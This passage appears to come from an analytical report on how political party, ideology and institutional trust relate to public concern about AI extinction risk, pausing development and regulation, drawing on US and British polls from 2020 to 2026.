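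The Clearer Thinking result is also consistent with a modest effect of politics. The three political measures overlap, and the regression estimated the effect of each with the other two held constant. If conservatives in general were slightly less concerned, that effect could have been split among the three measures, leaving none of them significant. A joint test of all three would have avoided this problem.

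The results for individual concerns are a useful check because they are simple correlations. Travis M. listed only correlations stronger than 0.15, and none was between conservatism and concern about superintelligence, the closest of the 16 concerns to an AI catastrophe. A correlation of 0.14 would have been left off the list, even though it would have been statistically significant in a sample of 403 and, by the conversion above, could correspond to a gap of about 14 points. The survey is good evidence against a huge ideological divide on superintelligence in late 2025, but not against a divide of the size that other polls found in 2026.

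Conservatism did correlate with lower concern about inequality caused by AI (−0.22) and about bias and discrimination (−0.16), explaining about 5% and 3% of the variance respectively. For inequality, the correlation was almost the same with fiscal and social conservatism as with general conservatism. The left and right disagreed about both subjects long before AI became a concern, and Travis M. suggests that people's general attitudes to them may have carried over.

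In a poll of 1,001 registered voters that Fox News published in December 2025, more than four in ten Democrats and more than four in ten Republicans expected AI to widen the income gap. Conservatives may therefore expect about as much inequality from AI as liberals do, but mind it less. If so, political values affected how bad the outcome seemed but not whether people expected it. The two surveys used different samples and questions, so this is only suggestive.

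### Extinction and loss of control in the 2026 polls

The most detailed party figures on extinction come from Public First's online poll for Politico, which ran on 13–15 September 2026. The risk was "almost certain" for 17% of respondents on both the left and the right. The Blaze reported that the left chose "significant" more often (26% to 17%) and "moderate" slightly more often (29% to 27%), so most of the gap was in the "significant" answer.

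This pattern would be odd if Kamala Harris's voters simply thought AI was somewhat more dangerous than Donald Trump's voters did. In that case, the two groups' private estimates of the risk might follow bell curves of the same shape, with the curve for Harris voters a little further towards danger. A shift large enough to produce the gaps at "significant" and "moderate" would also put about a quarter of Harris voters in the "almost certain" group, but only 17% chose that answer.

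The poll gives no sign that Harris voters are more likely to call extinction almost certain. The people who gave that answer may be an unusual group whose views have little to do with party. Some may be fatalistic about everything, and others may have clicked an answer without much thought.

News reports of the poll give slightly different totals. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) put the share who saw at least a moderate risk at 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters, while The Blaze put it at 72% and 61%. Rounding could explain the difference among Trump voters but probably not the one among Harris voters. The gap between the two groups is 10 points in the first report and 11 in the second. The poll's margin of error was 2.2 points for all 2,064 adults. With about 700 voters on each side, the margin on the gap would be at least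 5 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Other polls found less division. YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News on 16–18 September and found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that their views did not closely follow partisanship. Harm to people covers much more than extinction, so the two September polls do not contradict each other. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, written by the researchers behind the poll, reports that 56% of Americans in April 2025 worried that AI would threaten the future of humanity. The researchers described apprehension about AI's effects as relatively consistent across the two parties.

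The largest recent survey to ask about the likelihood of extinction was The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, which ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI extinction likely, but this figure covers all voters, so it doesn't show whether party predicts the belief. Jain also found that 25% of voters held this belief but did not rank AI among their two most important issues, leaving only about 2% who both expected extinction and ranked AI that highly. If Kahan is right that people defend risk beliefs when those beliefs signal which side they are on, a subject of such low priority is unlikely to come under strong partisan pressure.

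### Pace, pauses and regulation

If politics mostly affects what people want done about AI, partisan gaps should be wider on policy questions than on forecasts. The fairest test is to ask the same respondents both kinds of question, since that removes differences between samples.

The Politico poll asked whether AI is "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks, or whether development should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Among Harris voters, 58% supported a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters. This 14-point gap was larger than the gap of 9 to 11 points on the risk to humanity, but the difference is too small to show that the pause was more divisive.

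The Annenberg survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026 found a larger partisan gap on regulation than on AI's expected impact. 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans said AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years would be negative, while 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Allowing for weighting, each gap has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the 5-point gap on impact could be due to chance, but the 22-point gap on regulation is too large for that. Annenberg's previous survey, in February and March, found similar gaps of 7 and 24 points.

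The gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether AI is advancing too quickly was 5 points in one poll and 22 points in another. In a YouGov (2026) poll conducted from 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought it was. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported figures of 76% and 54% from an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. If each party made up two-fifths of the AP-NORC sample, the margin of error on the 22-point gap would be about 6 points.

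| Question and date in 2026 | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity (September) | 17% | 17% | 0 | The Blaze |
| At least a significant risk that it will (September) | 43% | 34% | 9 | The Blaze |
| Negative impact on the US (June–July) | 41% | 36% | 5 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Negative impact on jobs (June–July) | 66% | 50% | 16 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
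| Negative impact on the environment (June–July) | 58% | 37% | 21 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI is moving too fast (May–June) | 71% | 66% | 5 | YouGov |
| AI is moving too fast (September) | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow |
| Development should pause (September) | 58% | 44% | 14 | The Blaze |
| Government has regulated too little (June–July) | 80% | 58% | 22 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

Party gaps seem to be larger when a question touches on something the parties already disagree about. They clearly disagree about environmental harm, and Democrats and Republicans differed about as much over AI's effect on the environment as over regulation, even though the first is a forecast and the second is a policy question. New medical treatments are mostly not a partisan issue, and 57% of each party expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research when Annenberg asked in February and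 March.

The same distinction appears among policy questions. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Labow reported similar shares in both parties. Republicans and Democrats also agreed about protecting workers. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Republicans placed more importance than Democrats on economic growth and competition with countries such as China, and less on limiting environmental damage. In a May survey of 1,002 registered voters (Fox News, 2026), six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

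Part of the gap on regulation may reflect opinions of the current administration, because Annenberg asked what the government had done so far while a Republican was president. Only 9% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats thought the government had regulated too much, but 31% of Republicans and only 12% of Democrats thought it had done about the right amount. Republicans who trusted the president to handle AI could choose that answer even if they were as worried as Democrats.

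But loyalty to the president can't fully explain the gap. In 2023, when Joe Biden was president, Rethink Priorities found that Democrats were more in favour than Republicans of a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. A long-standing disagreement about the role of government would explain a gap in the same direction under both presidents.

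The same survey found no party difference on a pause in some kinds of AI research, which 51% of adults supported and 25% opposed. The question described an open letter from some technology leaders calling for the pause and gave the opposing view of others. Rethink Priorities suggested that people might have imagined companies pausing voluntarily, without government involvement. If that is right, the parties supported caution to a similar degree in 2023 but differed on whether a federal agency should have the power to impose it.

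Support for regulation sometimes looks bipartisan. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that majorities in both parties supported five specific proposals under consideration in Congress. This may be partly because a concrete rule is easier to accept than regulation in general. However, the parties can still differ widely when majorities of both agree. The Annenberg Public Policy Center described support for regulation as bipartisan when 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little.

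Expectations about AI seem to predict views on regulation better than party does. In the same Annenberg survey, 83% of people who expected AI's impact to be very negative wanted more regulation, compared with 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. This 40-point gap is larger than the 24-point gap between the parties, although comparing people at the two extremes inflates it.

Rethink Priorities ran regressions that controlled for party, age, sex and other traits, along with people's other attitudes to AI. People who thought extinction within 50 years more likely were also more supportive of a pause. They tended to favour regulation too, but that association was not robust. Democrats' greater support for regulation is therefore weak evidence that they think extinction more likely.

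The disagreement over pace is harder to explain. Between the YouGov and AP-NORC polls, the gap on whether AI was moving too fast appeared to grow from 5 points to 22. The Los Angeles Times reported that by late September, leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown and Trump was resisting one because he feared that China would gain an advantage. Some Republicans who followed the news may have adopted the president's position out of party loyalty, while others may have found his argument about China convincing.

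The polls also differed in method. AP-NORC drew its sample from a panel that recruits people at random, while YouGov uses volunteers. The AP-NORC question was also specifically about development in the United States. With only two polls, the effects of these differences can't be separated from a change in opinion.

Fox polls also found more support for slower AI development among Democrats. In December 2025, eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development over rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries such as China, and Democrats and liberals were more likely than Republicans and conservatives to choose caution. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that six in ten voters thought the use of AI was moving too fast, again with more Democrats than Republicans saying so.

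The direction of the party difference on pace is fairly consistent across polls, but the direction of the age difference is not. Voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to call the pace too fast in the Fox poll about jobs, but people over 60 were less likely than those under 30 to do so in the AP-NORC poll. A difference between groups that appears in only one poll deserves little weight, even when it is statistically significant.

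The figures for independents are particularly uncertain. Annenberg reported in its press release that 72% of independents wanted more regulation in February and March, but its later tables give 61% for the same months. The independents in the tables include people who did not state a party, so the two figures may describe different groups. The sample had only 162 independents, so moving a few dozen people between categories could change the result substantially.

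### When the public expects advanced AI

There is very little data on whether party predicts timelines. None of these polls compares the years in which Democrats and Republicans expect AI to match humans at most tasks.

The closest question, which Rethink Priorities asked in 2023, was whether AI would ultimately become more intelligent than people. An estimated 67% of adults thought this at least moderately likely, including about 40% who thought it at least highly likely. Another 15% thought it not at all likely. Older people were much more sceptical than younger ones, and women were more sceptical than men. The report does not mention a difference between the parties.

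But "ultimately" has no deadline, so the answers don't separate people who expect this in 2030 from people who expect it in 2300. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group for tighter controls on advanced AI, found that a majority of Americans expected someone to develop superhuman AI, but this finding also doesn't show when they expected it.

We also can't infer people's AI timelines from their support for a pause. In the Rethink Priorities survey, women were less likely than men to think AI would surpass human intelligence, but more likely to support a pause. If we had guessed their timelines from their policy views, we would have got the direction wrong. We could easily make the same mistake with Democrats, who are more likely to favour a pause in the 2026 polls but might do so because of jobs or the environment.

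There is an indirect way to look for a difference in timelines, which is to compare extinction estimates over short and long periods. Suppose Ana and Ben both think there is a 20% chance that AI will cause extinction soon after it surpasses human intelligence. Ana thinks there is a 60% chance of its doing so within 10 years, while Ben puts that at 20%. Both think there is a 90% chance within 50 years. Multiplying the two steps gives their estimates:

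Within 10 years: Ana 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%; Ben 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

Within 50 years: Ana 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%; Ben 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%

Two people who disagree only about when AI will surpass humans could give estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe that differ threefold over 10 years and not at all over 50. If they agreed about the dates but not about the danger, their estimates would differ over both periods. A survey that published both estimates by party could therefore give some idea of whether Democrats and Republicans expect AI to surpass humans at different times.

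Rethink Priorities asked about both periods and did not mention a party difference for either. This gives no sign that the parties have different timelines, but the test was not very sensitive. Only 9% of adults thought extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years, so even if one party had been twice as likely as the other to think so, the gap would have been only about 6 points. The question would also miss any disagreement among people who expect advanced AI soon but think it will be safe.

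One reason to expect a small partisan gap in timelines is that Democrats report hearing more about AI. In Annenberg's June–July survey, 81% of Democrats had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about it, compared with 72% of Republicans. People who follow AI news may expect faster progress. If so, the gap could come from exposure to information rather than political values. To test this, a survey would have to ask in what year respondents expect AI to reach a defined level, then compare Democrats and Republicans who had heard equally much about AI.

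## Surveys of values and trust in institutions

Some researchers have measured people's values and beliefs directly, rather than relying on party labels, with questions about redistribution, authority, hierarchy or trust. Most of them then asked about regulation or particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis. Their results show which political values and beliefs go with which opinions about AI. None of the results include catastrophe estimates, though a few come close.

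### Two political dimensions in Britain

The British Social Attitudes survey measures political orientation with two Likert scales. For each scale, respondents say how strongly they agree or disagree with a set of statements, and researchers average the answers into a single score. The left-right statements cover economic matters such as redistribution and the power of big business. The libertarian-authoritarian statements cover obedience, criminal sentencing, censorship and similar matters. "Libertarian" here means opposed to strict social control, not opposed to taxes, so a socialist can score as a libertarian.

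*How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025), the British study that Perez and Dutta co-wrote, compared the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third, and the most libertarian third with the most authoritarian. Each group had about 1,080 people. Respondents rated how beneficial each of eight uses of AI would be and how concerned they were about it. Subtracting concern from benefit gave a net score between −3 and +3. In the table, a positive number means the right-wing or authoritarian group was more favourable.

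| Use of AI | Right minus left | Authoritarian minus libertarian |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing welfare eligibility | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| Facial recognition in policing | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| Assessing loan repayment risk | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Mental health chatbots | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Large language models | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Detecting cancer risk | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Robotic care assistants | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Driverless cars | 0.0 | −0.5 |

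Left and right differed mainly in how concerned they were. For example, 36% of the left-wing group and 35% of the right-wing group thought mental health chatbots were beneficial, but 68% of the left and 59% of the right were concerned about them. The left also worried more about specific harms. For facial recognition, 63% of the left and 45% of the right chose false accusations as a concern. For robotic care assistants, 62% of the left and 44% of the right chose job losses.

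Politics seems to matter most when the state uses AI to judge people. It matters much less for large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, although these are the closest of the eight to the technology that catastrophe warnings are about. The two political scales, together with ethnicity, digital skills, income, age and education, explained 16% of the variance in views of facial recognition but only 4% for large language models. The gaps in the table also look wider because it compares opposite thirds.

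Sippy and colleagues expected libertarians to welcome AI that widens consumer choice and to distrust AI used by the state. As expected, libertarians were more favourable than authoritarians to driverless cars and less favourable to facial recognition, but they were also slightly less favourable to large language models, which are mostly a consumer product. When other traits were controlled for, driverless cars were the only use that libertarians viewed significantly more favourably.

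Libertarians were also more likely than authoritarians (77% against 67%) to say that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. The scale covers matters such as censorship and sentencing, not opposition to government in general, and someone who dislikes censorship and harsh sentences may have no objection to regulating companies. An analyst looking for people who want the state out of both economic and private life would have to pick out respondents who are right-wing on one scale and libertarian on the other. The published comparisons treat each scale separately, so they provide little evidence about this group.

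The left-wing group was more concerned about AI, but the two groups differed little on whether it needs rules, with 76% of the left-wing group and 70% of the right-wing group choosing laws and regulations.

### Cultural values in the United States

The British right was more favourable to AI than the left, but American conservatives have sometimes been less favourable than liberals. In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021 and found that conservatives were less supportive of both using AI and government regulation of it. Their low support for regulation was therefore not a sign of confidence in AI.

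Alongside political orientation, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured four values with four questions each. They took two from Kahan's research on cultural cognition: individualism, the belief that people should secure their own well-being without help or interference from society, and egalitarianism, the desire for more equality between groups that differ in race, gender, wealth or power. The other two were general risk aversion and techno-scepticism, a distrust of new technology and of the people who develop it.

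Adding these four values to demographic traits and political orientation made opinions about AI much easier to predict. The researchers used a structural equation model, which estimates several linked regressions together. The full model explained 20% of the variance in support for government regulation and 26% of the variance in the belief that AI would benefit society. When the researchers removed the paths from the four values to people's opinions of AI, these figures fell to 8% and 11%.

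But part of that improvement is nearly circular, because one of the techno-scepticism questions asked whether technology has become "dangerous and unmanageable", and agreeing with that is close to giving an opinion of AI. The survey counts this answer as a cultural value, but it is also a factual belief. If conservatives and liberals differed on it, and this led them to different catastrophe estimates, the cause would be a difference in factual beliefs.

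Individualism and egalitarianism are better tests of whether values affect how people see AI. Individualists were more supportive of using AI, as they tend to be with other technologies. Egalitarians usually see more danger in new technologies, but in this survey they too tended to be more supportive. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that people may have expected automated decisions to weaken unfair hierarchies. Under Kahan's theory, the two groups would take opposite sides once views on a risk become a sign of group identity, but in 2021 they had not divided this way over AI.

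The effect of politics also depended on what the AI was used for. Conservatives were less favourable to AI in general but more favourable to predictive policing and autonomous weapons. British authoritarians similarly favoured facial recognition in policing. People in both countries seem to have judged these systems partly by their views of the police or the army, which may have little to do with how dangerous they thought AI was.

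The researchers also surveyed 425 master's students who had just finished a course on AI, and most of them worked in computing. The students rated AI's benefit to society 0.82 points higher than the public did on a five-point scale, but rated systems that recommend news and products 0.16 points lower. Those systems are very profitable for the computing industry, so career bias should have made the students especially positive about them. The students also differed from the public in age, education, politics and all four values, so self-interest is only one possible explanation for their optimism.

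### Conservatism and perceived risk before ChatGPT

The best-known evidence that conservatives see more risk in AI comes from *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021), which reports five studies conducted before ChatGPT existed. Castelo and Ward expected conservatives to be more sensitive to threats and therefore less willing to rely on AI for important tasks. The studies focused on systems for particular jobs, such as driving, rather than on a hypothetical AI with human abilities in every area.

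In the first study, 400 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated the use of AI to diagnose disease and drive cars. Participants who were more socially conservative saw more risk in both uses and were less comfortable relying on them.

Castelo and Ward then used mediation analysis, which splits a correlation into a part that runs through an intermediate variable and a part that does not. For driverless cars, a rise of one standard deviation in conservatism went with a fall of 0.20 standard deviations in comfort. The same rise went with an increase of 0.21 in perceived risk, and each unit of perceived risk went with a fall of 0.76 in comfort. Multiplying the two steps gives the part that runs through risk:

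0.21 × (−0.76) ≈ −0.16

This left only −0.04 of the original −0.20, too little to distinguish from zero. For medical diagnosis, perceived risk accounted for −0.08 of −0.12.

The calculation assumes that conservatism affects perceived risk, which then affects comfort. The study measured all three at the same time, so the data can't confirm that order. Conservatives might have been uncomfortable with driverless cars for another reason, such as a love of driving, and then rated the cars as risky because of that discomfort. If we treat the published figures as simple correlations and reverse the order, discomfort accounts for about 0.15 (0.20 × 0.76) of the 0.21 link between conservatism and perceived risk, so the reversed order fits nearly as well as the original.

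A third factor could also have caused both the discomfort and the sense of risk. Castelo and Ward acknowledge that conservatives may have disliked the companies that made AI, which many conservatives saw as hostile to their views. If that dislike was the cause, the pattern could weaken or reverse as those companies' political reputations changed, even if no one's sensitivity to threats did.

Two further studies tested whether the stakes of a task mattered. In one, 417 people rated how much they would trust AI with 27 tasks, and conservatism predicted lower trust only for the more consequential ones. The effect was tiny, at 0.04 standard deviations. In the other, researchers randomly assigned 502 people to judge AI for either driving a car or recommending music. Conservatism predicted higher perceived risk for driving but not for music. This supports the idea that stakes matter, but it doesn't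 show that perceived risk caused the distrust, because the researchers didn't vary how risky the car seemed.

The last two studies tested whether appealing to values conservatives were thought to hold would make them more supportive. In the fourth, 400 people read an argument for AI in healthcare based either on fairness or on purity, which here meant reducing the number of diseased and infected people. Conservatism predicted lower support among those who read the fairness argument but not among those who read the purity argument. This difference came mainly from liberals, who were less supportive if they read the purity argument than if they read the fairness argument (7.07 against 7.90). Conservatives were about equally supportive either way. In the fifth study, 200 conservatives read an appeal either to purity, tradition and loyalty or to fairness and care. Average support was 6.23 for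 the first appeal and 6.26 for the second.

Only one question in this research came close to measuring expectations of catastrophe. Participants in the first study rated the risk of relying on AI in general after reading that AI might become more intelligent than humans, develop its own goals and start to hurt people. More conservative participants gave slightly higher ratings, but the correlation was only 0.08 and could easily have been due to chance. The research is therefore good evidence that conservatives were somewhat warier of certain uses of AI around 2021, but weak evidence that they expected a disaster.

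### Whom each party trusts

The parties disagree much more about whom to trust with AI than about how risky it is. The clearest example is a YouGov survey of 2,700 adults from February and March 2020, which Calice, Bao and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin-Madison analysed in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They asked how far people trusted various institutions to keep society's best interests in mind as AI developed. Among Democrats, 79% had at least some trust in university scientists, compared with 48% of Republicans. For the White House, then under Donald Trump, the figures were 27% and 68%. Yet 75% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans thought AI was at least somewhat risky for democratic society.

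More recently, the Pew Research Center, which recruits its panel by random sampling, surveyed 3,605 adults in March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Overall, 44% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not.

| Institution and year | Democrats who trust it | Republicans who trust it |
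|---|---|---|
| University scientists (2020) | 79% | 48% |
| White House (2020) | 27% | 68% |
| United States as regulator of AI (2025) | 36% | 54% |
| European Union as regulator of AI (2025) | 54% | about a third |

Neither party was consistently more trusting than the other. Democrats trusted the European Union more than the United States, while Republicans trusted the United States more. Most people in both parties distrusted China, including 81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats. Answers about the United States may partly reflect opinions of the president.

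In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) repeated the Wisconsin research with 2,519 adults in October 2025. They report that Democrats and Republicans still differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, but that AI itself was not a polarised issue. The share who thought AI was very or extremely risky for society was 49% among Democrats and 47% among Republicans.

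Trust in technology companies has probably fallen. The Centre for the Governance of AI (2019) reported that Americans trusted those companies more than the government to manage AI. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that adults would rather leave decisions about superhuman AI to international scientific organisations, national regulators or independent scientific organisations than to the companies developing it.

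Outside the United States, evidence on trust mostly concerns whether people accept AI in public services. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a study in Thailand in which people's trust in the government's use of AI depended largely on their trust in the government. This seems natural when the government runs the system, but it is less clear that the same people would expect their government to prevent a disaster caused by a foreign company.

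### Why distrust can raise or lower an estimate

Many people distrust both AI companies and scientists, which should have opposite effects on their catastrophe estimates. Distrusting the companies gives people a reason to expect them to cut corners, which should raise their estimates, while distrusting scientists gives them a reason to discount scientists' warnings, which should keep their estimates low.

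Suppose four people differ only in whether they trust AI companies and whether they trust the scientists who warn about AI. The two who trust the companies start with a catastrophe estimate of 2%, and the two who don't start at 8%. After all four hear a warning, those who trust the scientists multiply their odds by 4, as Clara did in the earlier example, and the others, like Omar, don't change their estimates.

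| | Trusts scientists | Distrusts scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts AI companies | 7.5% | 2% |
| Distrusts AI companies | 26% | 8% |

Both kinds of trust have a large effect here. But a survey that combined them into a single trust score would show almost no effect, because the person who trusts everyone (7.5%) and the person who trusts no one (8%) give similar estimates.

The 2025 Wisconsin survey may contain an example of this. Eom and colleagues grouped people by how much authority they gave science, based on their confidence in scientific knowledge, deference to scientists and belief that science and technology benefit society. In the low group, 53% thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, compared with 44% in the middle group and 48% in the high group. If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on each difference would be about 5 points, so the 4-point rise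 from the middle group to the high group could be chance. The groups differed much more clearly in their beliefs about benefits, with 37% of the high group expecting AI to be very or extremely beneficial, compared with 18% of the low group.

People who respect science may worry about AI because scientists warn about it, but also feel reassured because scientists are building it. These two effects would partly cancel out in survey answers about risk. But Eom and colleagues' measure includes the belief that technology is good for society, so it was bound to predict optimism about AI to some extent.

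Distrust of government is even harder to interpret. It should raise a catastrophe estimate if the person thinks officials would fail to control a dangerous system, which is how Tom reached 16% and Ruth only 4%. But it can also make people less willing to give officials new powers. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Justin Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who trusted the government more were more supportive of regulating AI, from slowing its development to banning some systems, while people who trusted AI companies more were less supportive.

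Perceived risk also predicted support for regulation in that survey. But Justin Bullock and his colleagues were explaining that support, so their results don't show whether trust in government raises or lowers people's estimates of extinction risk.

### Could trust account for the partisan gap?

The most direct test would compare the estimates of Democrats and Republicans who have the same level of trust. Surveys that don't allow this comparison can still indicate how much of the gap trust could explain. As with age earlier, the calculation multiplies the difference in trust between the parties by the difference in estimates between people who trust the institution and people who don't.

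In Pew's survey, Republicans were 18 points more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI. In the September 2026 Politico poll, Harris voters were 9 points more likely than Trump voters to see at least a significant risk that AI would destroy humanity. Trust in American regulation could explain all 9 points only if distrustful people were 50 points more likely than trusting people to see such a risk (0.18 × 50 = 9). That is more than the 33-point difference in concern about extinction between the youngest and oldest adults in 2023. If the difference were a more ordinary 15 points, trust would explain less than 3 of the 9. The trust gap may have widened since March 2025, but it would have to be very large to change this conclusion.

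The same calculation for trust in science gives the wrong direction. Republicans were about 32 points less likely than Democrats to trust university scientists in 2020. In the 2025 survey, people who gave science little authority were about 4 points more likely than those who gave it a lot to see AI as very risky. Together, these figures imply that Republicans would be about 1 point more likely than Democrats to see AI as very risky, but recent polls on extinction have mostly found Democrats more worried. The calculation mixes two surveys and two measures of trust, and a risk to society can be much less severe than extinction. It could also miss an effect that depends on hearing scientists warn about extinction, since neither Wisconsin survey asked whether people believed those warnings.

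Trust in the media could affect which warnings people believe. In the 2020 survey, about two-thirds of Republicans thought the news had a liberal bias, while more than half of Democrats thought it was neutral. A Republican who thinks the news is biased has an extra reason to doubt a report that a prominent scientist expects AI to kill everyone, even if she would have believed the scientist in person. Researchers who measured only trust in scientists would miss this effect and might attribute the remaining gap between the parties to party loyalty.

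## How the partisan gap changed from 2021 to 2026

YouGov found that the share of liberals concerned that AI will end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45% to 44%. Liberal values alone can't explain the current gap, because liberals were not the more worried group in 2023. A full explanation has to include something that changed in those three years, such as the news, the president, the positions of party leaders, or who called themselves liberal.

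### Concern about extinction in YouGov's polls

YouGov first asked this question on 3 April 2023, right after one about whether AI would overtake human intelligence and another about a pause in AI development, which mentioned technology leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". To check whether these questions had made people more likely to report concern, YouGov dropped the intelligence question from its follow-up the next week and asked about the pause later in the survey. Concern was 46% both times, so question order probably explains little of the movement in later polls.

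YouGov used the original wording again in November, in *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). Concern then fell until the end of 2024, when MarketingProfs, a website for marketers, reported a YouGov figure of 36%. Concern was rising again by summer 2025, according to YouGov (2025).

| Interview dates | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
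| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | YouGov |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% | YouGov |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | YouGov |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 | 39% | YouGov |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | MarketingProfs |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | YouGov |

These totals make it doubtful that conservatives' views stayed the same throughout. Concern in the whole population fell by 10 points in 20 months, far more than the margin of error. If conservatives followed the general trend, they became less worried during 2023 and 2024, then returned almost to their starting level. Liberal concern may have fallen in the same way and then risen much more. In that case, the two groups moved apart mostly after the end of 2024, and liberal concern rose by more than 19 points from its lowest level.

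The 3-point conservative lead in 2023 could easily be due to chance if it came from the November survey, but probably isn't if it came from the much larger April survey. Either way, the gap between liberals and conservatives was small at first.

By early 2026, Democrats seem to have been more worried than Republicans. In a YouGov survey of 2,177 adults that ended on 1 March, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race. Given that wording, some of them may have been thinking of nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. An overlapping Fox News poll found Republicans among the voters most concerned that AI would take control of humans, so the change did not appear in every question about AI.

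### Concern about daily life in Pew's surveys

The Pew Research Center has the longest survey series by party. It asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited, from Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026). Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

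| Year | Democrats | Republicans | More concerned party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 45% | Republicans by 14 points |
| 2022 | 31% | 45% | Republicans by 14 points |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | Republicans by 13 points |
| 2024 | 46% | 55% | Republicans by 9 points |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% | Democrats by 1 point |
| 2026 | 56% | 49% | Democrats by 7 points |

In 2021, Pew asked 10,260 people about "artificial intelligence computer programs", according to AI Impacts, a research group that catalogues surveys. This wording was slightly different from that of the later surveys, but the difference probably affected both parties alike. The 2026 sample was smaller, at 3,488 people, with a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026). That implies a margin of nearly 4 points on the gap between the parties, so the Democratic lead of 7 points was probably real. The 1-point lead in 2025 means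 only that the parties were about level.

Between 2022 and 2023, concern rose by 15 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans, so the gap barely changed. The attention that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 apparently made supporters of both parties more wary. The gap closed over the next two years because Republican concern fell by 9 points and Democratic concern rose by 5. Since 2025, almost all the change has been among Democrats.

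The national total was 52% in both 2023 and 2026 because a 10-point rise among Democrats offset a 10-point fall among Republicans.

The gaps in the Pew and YouGov series both swung by 20 points between 2023 and 2026. Democrats and Republicans contributed equally to the swing in Pew's series, while liberals accounted for nearly all of it in YouGov's. In Pew's breakdown by ideology, concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats, very close to the rise YouGov found among liberals. It did not change significantly among moderates in either party. Concern fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, whereas YouGov found little change among conservatives.

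The difference between the questions could account for this. In 2023, a conservative might have rated his concern about AI at 6 out of 10 and his excitement at 3. If he then found AI useful at work, his excitement might have risen to 6 by 2026 while his concern stayed at 6. He would have moved from "more concerned than excited" to "equally concerned and excited" without becoming less concerned. Many Republicans seem to have made this move. The share who felt equally concerned and excited grew from 31% to 40%, while the share who were mainly excited rose only from 9% to 10%.

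Pew also asked people to forecast AI's effect on jobs, which is closer to estimating the risk of catastrophe than saying how they feel about AI. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In 2026, 68% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats did. Democrats therefore changed what they expected AI to do as well as how they felt about it. Republicans became less likely to be mainly concerned about AI over the same two years, but their expectations about jobs hardly changed, so those expectations can't explain why their concern fell.

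### Other polls from 2023 and 2025

Other polls support the view that Republicans were at least as worried as Democrats in 2023. Republicans were more likely to see a risk to humankind in the Ipsos survey, which ran from 9 to 15 May according to Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds*. In the 2023 YouGov poll that the AI Policy Institute commissioned and Axios covered, the parties were almost level on the threat to human existence, at 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats, according to iHeart.

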